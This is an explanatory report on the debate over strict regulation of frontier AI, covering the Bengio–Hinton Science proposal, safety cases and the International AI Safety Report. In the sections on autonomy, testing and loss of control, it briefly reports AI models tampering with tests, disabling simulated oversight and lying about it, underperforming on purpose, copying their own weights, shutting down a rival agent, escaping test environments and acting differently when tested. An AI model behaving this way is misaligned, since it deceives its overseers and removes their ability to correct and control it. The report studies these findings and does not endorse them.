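# Calls for strict regulation of frontier AI: the case for and against

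## What strict regulation of frontier AI means, and who is asking for it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. A few companies build frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and for most of the technology's history they have set their own safety rules. Since 2023, a growing number of AI researchers have asked governments to quickly replace those rules with binding law. Other researchers, some companies and advocates of openly shared models argue that such law would do more harm than good.

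Proposals for "strict" regulation of frontier AI range from only requiring companies to publish their safety tests to stopping the development of more capable models altogether. What a government can usefully demand depends partly on how companies build and release the models, because regulators can inspect or forbid different things at each stage.

### From training to release

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights or parameters. Leading models have billions or trillions of these numbers, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, for instance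 in predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by showing it examples of good work and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct sum. Finally, the developer turns the model into a product by joining it to other software, such as a chat window, content filters and tools for browsing the web. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

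Because these abilities come from training rather than a programmer's instructions, developers cannot fully predict what a new model will do and have to test it. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), check for particular dangerous skills such as help with a cyberattack, and employ "red teams", people who try to make the model misbehave. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result does not show that the ability is absent. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. These limits apply to any law that relies on testing before release.

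Lawmakers also have to decide which models a rule covers. Many have chosen a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations (FLOP). This lets developers estimate before training starts whether a model will be covered. But developers now improve models partly by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

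Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers keep the training data and code private.

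Open weights let a university or a small firm build on a model it could not afford to train, adapt it to a minority language, or keep patients' records off another company's servers. They also let users strip out the safeguards. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, but neither they nor the developer can recall copies people have already saved. An order to patch or withdraw a model therefore works on a closed model but largely fails on an open one, which is why strict rules threaten open-weight developers more than others. The stakes are considerable, since Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year at the end of 2025. Defenders of open release often ask regulators to consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. However, a series of small increases in risk,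 each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

Companies also use new models internally before release, sometimes for their own research, and outsiders see little of this use. Rules that apply only from the day of release do not cover it.

### The instruments, from mild to strict

Seven kinds of rule recur in the debate:

- Disclosure: a developer must publish, or give to an authority, information such as which safety tests it ran and what they found.
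- Incident reporting: a developer must tell an authority about serious safety or security failures.
- Audits: someone examines the developer's models or practices against a standard, preferably someone from outside the company. The auditor may review a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, by which the developer shows that a system's risk is acceptable.
- Liability: whoever causes harm has a legal duty to pay for it. Under negligence the duty arises only if care was lacking; under strict liability it arises in any case.
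- Licensing: a company may not develop or release a model without a government's prior permission.
- Slowdown: governments limit how fast developers may advance, for example by capping the computing power that goes into new models.
- Prohibition: the law forbids a kind of system outright. The usual candidate is superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

The order of this list is rough, because strict liability with very large damages could deter a company more than a licence that officials hand out freely. Disclosure, reporting, audits and liability normally let the company decide whether to build and release a model. Licensing, slowdowns and prohibitions take away at least part of that decision, and most of the bitterness in the debate concerns these measures.

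### The basic argument and the main objections

The case for binding rules begins with harm to people other than the developer. When someone uses a model to make fake sexual images of a stranger, the victim suffers and the developer mostly does not, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. In a statement quoted in Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Some harm is also irreversible, because nobody can take back published weights or an engineered virus. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop them, may be irreversible too.

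The points about outsiders and competition apply to many industries, and would support ordinary regulation like that for factories or banks. The case for licensing and anything stricter depends mainly on the point about irreversibility, for which the evidence is most disputed.

Opponents object for different reasons. Some say the evidence of catastrophic danger is too weak to legislate on. Others expect the rules to slow useful innovation or hand the lead to China. Another objection is the suspicion, described in ynet's September 2026 report *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, that the largest companies want to write the rules themselves, shut out smaller competitors and squeeze out open models.

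### The supporters, and what changed in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which all current frontier models use. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He left Google in 2023 after a decade there, partly because of his age and partly to speak publicly about the technology.

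Geoffrey Hinton had spent his career trying to make computers learn the way brains do, in order to understand brains. In early 2023 he came to suspect that computers had a better way of learning. *Objevili jsme tajemství nesmrtelnosti. Špatná zpráva je, že to není pro nás* (Britské listy, 2023), a Czech account of an interview with him, sets out his reasoning. A brain runs on about 30 watts, but every brain is a little different, so people pass on what they know slowly, by imitation. Digital models use far more energy, but a developer can run many copies of one model and share what one copy learns with all the others at once. Hinton had expected machines to become more intelligent than people in 30 to 50 years. He shortened that estimate to between five and 20 years, but would not rule out one year or a hundred.

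Hinton's argument was about how two kinds of intelligence work. He had no accident to cite as evidence, and he admitted to enormous uncertainty. His 2016 prediction about AI and radiologists' jobs did not come true, as he acknowledged in testimony recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026).

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, changed his mind in the same months, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. Before then he had worked on making AI more intelligent and on applying it to medicine and the climate. He explained in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether people's or the AI's own, and that the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. "I should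 have seen some of the most serious risks earlier," he said.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations. He is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). As a non-profit, LawZero has no shareholders to enrich, but its case for public funding rests on the premise that the leading companies are training their models unsafely.

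Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had already argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine built to pursue a fixed objective will resist correction if its designers have stated the objective wrongly. He also signed the 2023 letter, and he wants developers to have to prove that their systems are safe. He founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on this problem, with money from Open Philanthropy. Critics often point out that the foundation is close to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has done much to promote concern about AI catastrophe.

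### The critics

Of the three Turing laureates, only LeCun is not deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments were "totally preventable" and came from badly designed barriers. He also said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and named effective altruism. He may well be right about the incidents, but that does not settle whether to regulate, since safety law usually deals with preventable accidents.

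LeCun led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 and left in late 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The company's strategy assumes that large language models, the kind OpenAI and Anthropic build, are a slow and limited route to human-level intelligence. LeCun's calm about those models and his pitch to investors both rest on this view. He held it long before the company existed, so this is hardly proof of bad faith, but he now has a financial interest in it.

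Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep-learning team and the online education company Coursera, and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. He wants governments to regulate applications, such as a medical device or a lending system, rather than the underlying models, because the same model can be used for good or bad purposes. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies and joined Amazon's board in 2024, so he has a stake in both cheap access to models and a large company that sells them.

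Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have less obvious commercial interests, though they became well known for *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book that disputes exaggerated claims about AI. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will arrive over decades as people and institutions adapt. They therefore think governments should strengthen society's defences and be wary of drastic limits on the models. Both also take part in the safety debate. Kapoor belonged to the writing group of Bengio's 2026 report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, as were Hinton and Russell.

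### How strict is strict enough?

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published a joint list of demands in *Science*. But supporters of binding rules have never agreed on how far to go, and Hinton's own position has moved a long way. In May 2023 he wanted development to continue, with comparable resources for safety, Fortune (2023) reported. He told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that there was no chance of a pause because China would not join one. In February 2026 he asked Canadian senators to require thorough tests before release and publication of the results. That April, in remarks carried by Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026), he compared regulation to a steering wheel and objected to opponents who compare it to a brake.

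By September Hinton was also saying "We need to slow down." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he said this after a briefing for members of Congress and gave lawmakers about a year to act. In November he called for an agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the agency good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. This is licensing, and Hinton said explicitly that liability alone would not be enough. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes his example, thalidomide, a drug whose makers faced lawsuits only after it had caused severe birth defects. He had also stopped treating competition with China as decisive. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that he rejects the argument that the West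 must press on to stay ahead.

Bengio now calls for more than licensing. He told CBS News that the urgent task is to stop the advance towards more capable systems, and pointed to the computing power that companies use to train the next generation. He also wants treaties modelled on nuclear arms control. He does not specify how governments should pace the work.

People inside the companies make milder requests. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2026 statement that Shivam describes. It asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown but does not ask for a slowdown now. By December, Amodei wanted a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in September to prepare a safety case before any training run expected to bring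 a large jump in capability, and he backed uniform federal safety rules. But he added that pacing does not mean stopping, ynet reports. Both men run companies that would have to obey such rules and could probably afford to, which gives their support some weight but also adds to suspicion about their motives.

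## The 2024 proposal in Science by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest joint statement of what supporters of binding rules want. The four-page paper appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second international summit on AI safety. It argues that AI could soon become much more capable and act much more independently, and it lists what companies and governments should do before that happens.

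The 25 authors include Stuart Russell; the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died shortly before publication; and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four of the 25 work at Chinese universities, so some Chinese scientists share these demands, although this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. Several have ties to the industry, including Jeff Clune, who advises Google DeepMind, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

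Bengio, Hinton and 22 others published an earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023. It already called for more safety research, registration of models and readiness to license the most dangerous ones. The *Science* version, published seven months later, added that developers should have to prove their systems are safe and that rules should tighten automatically as AI improves.

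### The argument

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins by describing how fast AI is advancing. Every year, companies were tripling their investment in training the best models, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the best models was growing about tenfold a year, though this calculation is not in the paper and the figure for training methods comes from research on image recognition. The largest companies also had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors do not claim to know what will happen, but they want governments to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next.

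Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering at Oxford, had already objected to reasoning of this kind in comments on a speech by the British prime minister, published by the University of Oxford (2023). He argued that extrapolation is so inexact that thinking about long-term risks without data is unlikely to achieve much. The extrapolation has held up on speed, although that does not settle whether fast progress leads to catastrophe. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

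The next topic is autonomy. In 2024 most AI systems answered questions, but companies were working on "agents" that pursue goals and act in the world. By early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all using agents internally, and they let METR study the risks for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why an AI agent might pursue a goal that nobody intended. First, the rewards used in training rarely capture everything developers want. A model rewarded when its code passes tests, for example, may learn to tamper with the tests. Second, training never covers every situation, so a model that behaved well in training may behave badly somewhere new. A capable agent with the wrong goal could acquire money, win people's trust, or copy itself to other servers so that nobody could switch it off. It might not need to scheme, because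 companies and armies that fear falling behind may hand over decisions to AI and cut back on human checks.

In 2024, most of the evidence for this came from theory and laboratory experiments, as the authors acknowledged. There is more evidence now, but much of it still comes from artificial settings. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which Anthropic made several AI agents compete in a shared workspace, and its model Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

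The authors then argue that safety research and public institutions are not keeping up. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of publications on AI concern safety. This is a rough measure, since it counts papers rather than money and misses research that companies don't publish. Government rules, where they existed, were often voluntary and left out military systems and models still under development. An announcement of the paper, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), compared the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's budget was 670 times larger, though an AI regulator would hardly need as much, since the FDA approves medicines and also oversees food and medical devices from thousands of firms.

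The authors conclude from all this that governments should act early, because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They do not quantify the harm from either. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, or early rules very expensive, could accept every earlier step in the argument and still reject this conclusion.

### Money and information

The paper asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would pay for work such as understanding what happens inside a model, detecting answers that are false but convincing, and predicting dangerous abilities before training. Governments could add prizes or promise to buy safety technology that nobody has yet invented. This is a request rather than a proposed law, and it would be difficult to enforce as one. Training a model to follow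 instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling existing work.

The demands for information are more practical. Developers would register key facts about their frontier models and training data, and regulators would monitor the development of these models and the use of supercomputers. Large training runs are easier to monitor than most software projects because they need so many specialised chips. The proposal would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

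Developers would also have to report incidents, and the law would protect employees who speak out, because they often know things no inspector would find. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major models. He resigned and said publicly that the companies were not being nearly careful enough, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson wanted people to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture, which is hard to change by law.

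Outside auditors would get white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development. White-box access would let them examine the model's weights and internal computations as well as its answers. Fine-tuning access would let them train a copy further to see whether safety training had removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

Anthropic has voluntarily tried something similar. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it supplied test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. But it kept the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would have given other developers a road map for going faster. That is a reasonable argument against publication,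 but it is a weak reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator with a duty of secrecy, and a law could require companies to disclose it to one.

### Safety cases, automatic triggers and licences

Bengio and colleagues want developers of frontier models to have to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. This would reverse the normal burden of proof, under which a government that wants to stop the sale of new software has to show that it is harmful. They argue that tests easily miss problems, that governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise fast enough, and that developers know their own systems best.

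Under the proposal, the developer would write a safety case that identifies the possible hazards, describes its safeguards and makes claims that evidence could prove false. The developer would also have to show that the model will not cross certain red lines, such as spreading to other computers by itself. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, have experts and outside auditors check the safety case, and run their own tests. If the claims turned out to be false, the developer would be liable.

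The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. The authors think this makes safety cases acceptable to people who disagree about AI's future. If AI remains limited, as sceptics expect, developers can easily show that their models are safe.

The proposal also calls for automatic triggers. Governments would agree now on strict requirements that take effect only when AI reaches certain capabilities, and that relax if progress slows. For instance, a law might require a developer to protect a model's weights against foreign intelligence services once the model can carry out a major cyberattack by itself. A compute threshold is easier to check than a capability threshold, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

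However, somebody has to decide when a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic has set itself a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it revised the definition in 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same risk report, the company's best task-based tests had also "saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further improvement. A capability trigger is therefore less automatic than it sounds, and a legal one would need an official with the power to settle disputes.

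Until governments had passed such laws, the authors wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if a model showed specific dangerous abilities. Anthropic had gone further and promised to slow down or stop if it could not make its models safe enough. In 2026 it dropped the promise to do so unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that rigid promises become outdated, but a company can always withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and this is a large part of the case for law.

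The strictest measures apply only to exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. The authors said governments should be ready to license the development of these systems, restrict their independence in important social roles, halt work on them if worrying abilities appear, and require security strong enough to keep out state hackers. They did not ask for a licence for every frontier model of 2024, though Bengio and Hinton have since gone further. In practice, a safety case could become a licence if a regulator could block a release by rejecting the case. The authors called for "enforceable consequences" but did not say whether blocking a release would be one of them.

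### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors cite medicines, finance and nuclear energy as proof that governments can oversee dangerous technologies effectively. They take the safety case from aviation, medical devices and defence software. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, explain in their critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

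However, these industries can estimate failure rates in a way that AI developers can't. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and engineers estimate the risk in much the same way. A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates. Neither does aircraft software, for which regulators ask for evidence of a disciplined process of design, review and testing instead of a failure rate.

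Medicines are a more encouraging precedent for a technology that nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing exactly how they work. Trials can still show that a drug does more good than harm, because participants resemble later patients and most serious side effects occur often enough to count. Regulators could test AI in this way for many ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of FDA-style approval for frontier models, lists several preparations that should come first.

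Trials would work much less well for catastrophes, because a disaster that might happen once leaves no earlier cases to count. AI models, unlike drugs, may also recognise that they are in a trial. Anthropic has warned that its models may do so more often than its researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

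Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for AI but think developers use the term without following most of the method. A typical AI safety case is written after training and argues that the model is safe to release because tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step in checking those decisions. A proper safety case for AI would start before training, for example with a decision about what information on weapons to leave out of the training data, and would continue until the developer retired the model.

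They also find that AI lacks the shared standards of older industries, including agreement on which hazards count. Engineers usually judge a risk by combining its probability with its severity, but when the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a plant accept the remaining risk once reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. That is sensible for a chemical works, but it is much harder to see why an AI company should decide how much risk of extinction everyone else will bear. This is a good reason for the paper's insistence that governments set the limits.

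### Safety cases in practice

Anthropic has published the closest thing to real safety cases for frontier models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, examined whether Anthropic's models might act against human intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more ambitious. Its section on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) makes eight claims. One is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. The report supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, and tests of the new models. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

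A company can therefore write a safety case for a system it does not fully understand, but it is less clear whether the result should convince anyone. In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined the August document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and training. A safety case that relies on limited capabilities is the easy kind to make, and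 it will stop working if models keep improving.

The exercise still had some value, because Anthropic had put its claims in writing and outsiders could see which ones had failed. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it also disclosed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier assessment. But Anthropic could redact METR's reviews, and no regulator was ready to act on an unfavourable one. Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning a document that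 merely confirms what a company has already decided.

Bengio and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They acknowledged the limits of testing and wrote that rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI is an unsolved problem. They propose leaving wide safety margins, funding the missing research, and counting uncertainty against the developer in the meantime. If safety remains too difficult, they say, governments will need "extreme" measures to stop competitors from cutting corners.

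Opponents argue that demanding proof nobody can yet supply amounts to a ban. Developers of weak models can meet the demand by showing that their models are weak, but it might amount to a ban on very capable ones, which the authors seem willing to accept. If the authors are wrong about the danger, people will wait longer than necessary for better medicines and cheaper services, but if their opponents are wrong, the harm may be permanent. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, which the authors do not estimate.

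### Which demands have become law

Governments have mostly adopted the milder demands. The main examples are the EU's AI Act, whose duties for the largest models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethics | No law sets a minimum share |
| Registration of frontier models | Developers must notify the EU of models above a compute threshold |
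| Monitoring of supercomputers | A 2023 US order required reports on large computing clusters, until its repeal in January 2025 |
| Incident reporting | The EU and California require it for serious incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | California protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Auditors with deep access | The EU's regulator can demand access to a model for its own evaluation |
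| Safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers | The EU requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to win approval before release |
| Rules that tighten automatically with capability | The EU's stricter duties start mainly at a compute threshold, though officials can also designate a model for its capabilities |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | California's governor vetoed the best-known attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 |
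| Power to license or halt exceptionally capable models | The US government controlled some releases in 2026 without a licensing statute |

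## The International AI Safety Report and the dispute over how great the danger is

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors left open how likely a catastrophe is, although their case for acting early depends on it. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the most thorough attempt to assess the evidence. Governments asked for it at their first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The second edition, published in February 2026, gives no probability of a catastrophe either.

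A team of more than 30 people wrote the report, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then companies, civil society groups and a panel of government nominees commented on a fuller version. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel. The 29 include China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

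The makeup of the writing group might reassure sceptics who distrust a report whose chair campaigns for strict rules. Besides Kapoor, it included Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who has since joined Kapoor and Narayanan in arguing for a different response to AI. The report covers only research published before December 2025, which matters more than usual because the field changes so fast.

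### What the report finds

The report divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The evidence is best for misuse that is already common, such as scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, though nobody has systematic data on how often these happen. In experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text by humans, but such manipulation is not yet widespread. In one hacking competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in their attacks. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

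The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. That uncertainty is a good reason for the safeguards, but it does not show that a novice could succeed, since the difficulty of getting and handling the materials may still stop most people.

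Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as the potentially harmful answers that models gave to 19 percent of medical questions in one study. Malfunctions also include loss of control, though Bengio and colleagues consider only severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Such a case would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

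On ability, the report describes experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. An instruction like that comes close to inviting misbehaviour. Other models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. But the models of 2025 failed at routine steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks.

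The clearest examples of this tendency are small. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human raters made models better at convincing the raters that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Nobody knows whether errors like these would grow into dangerous aims in a much more capable system.

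People choose the setting in which an AI system operates. An agent with access to a company's cloud account has many more ways to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does. Competition gives companies a reason to grant that access before they have good safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control, that the relevant abilities were improving, and that there was too little evidence to tell how far they would improve. They noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Since then, agents have become much better at long tasks, and in the summer of 2026 some escaped from companies' test environments.

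The findings on systemic risk are milder. About 60 percent of jobs in rich countries involve tasks that AI could affect. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, though several others found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Tens of millions of people use "companion" chatbots, and a small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness.

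Bengio's public conclusions are more urgent than the report's. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), referring to early signs of deception and cheating. He is right that these concerns now have some empirical support. But the experiments show that models can behave badly under particular conditions, which is far from enough to estimate the probability of disaster.

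### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than evidence about its effects can be collected, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may impose useless rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Supporters of strict rules usually resolve the dilemma with a precautionary argument, which has a long history in environmental law. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which most of the world's governments adopted, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the case of AI, supporters argue that even a small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss can justify a large expense.

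Suppose, to use invented figures, that strict rules would cost the world $200 billion in compliance and lost innovation, and that a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces in a year. The rules are then worth having if they cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is $200 billion divided by $50 trillion. A cut from 2 percent to 1.5 percent would save an expected $250 billion, more than the rules cost, but a cut from 2 percent to 1.8 percent would save only $100 billion.

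This makes strict rules look like a small precaution against a very large loss, but critics reject the calculation for two main reasons. The first, which Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), is that the probabilities have no agreed basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an accepted theory of how they would happen, so the probabilities are only personal judgements expressed as numbers.

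The other reason is that the rules may not lower the probability. They might cover the wrong models, move development to countries with weaker rules, or keep defensive tools from the people who need them. The calculation requires estimates of the risk both with and without the rules, and forecasters have mostly estimated only the risk without them.

The precautionary argument also has trouble with very large losses. If a catastrophe would cost $5 quadrillion instead of $50 trillion, rules costing $200 billion need to cut its probability by only 0.004 percentage points to break even, so almost any measure passes a cost-benefit test. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution can forbid every option, because regulation carries risks too. Someone who believes that slowing AI would delay a vaccine for the next great pandemic can use the same calculation to argue against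 regulation.

If a government refuses to use any probability estimate and decides against strict rules, it is still in effect assuming that the risk is small or that the rules would not work, and it should be able to explain why.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys are the usual source for the missing probability. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues have run the largest ones. The best known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, instead had experts argue with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, first in a large tournament and then in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

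| When and who | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: 352 AI researchers | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad", for example human extinction | 5% |
| 2022: 738 AI researchers | The same | 5% |
| 2023: 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 5% |
| 2023: part of the same sample | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% |
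| 2023: another part of the sample | Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | 10% |
| 2022: tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| 2023: 11 worried and 11 sceptical forecasters | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Worried 20%, sceptical 0.12% |

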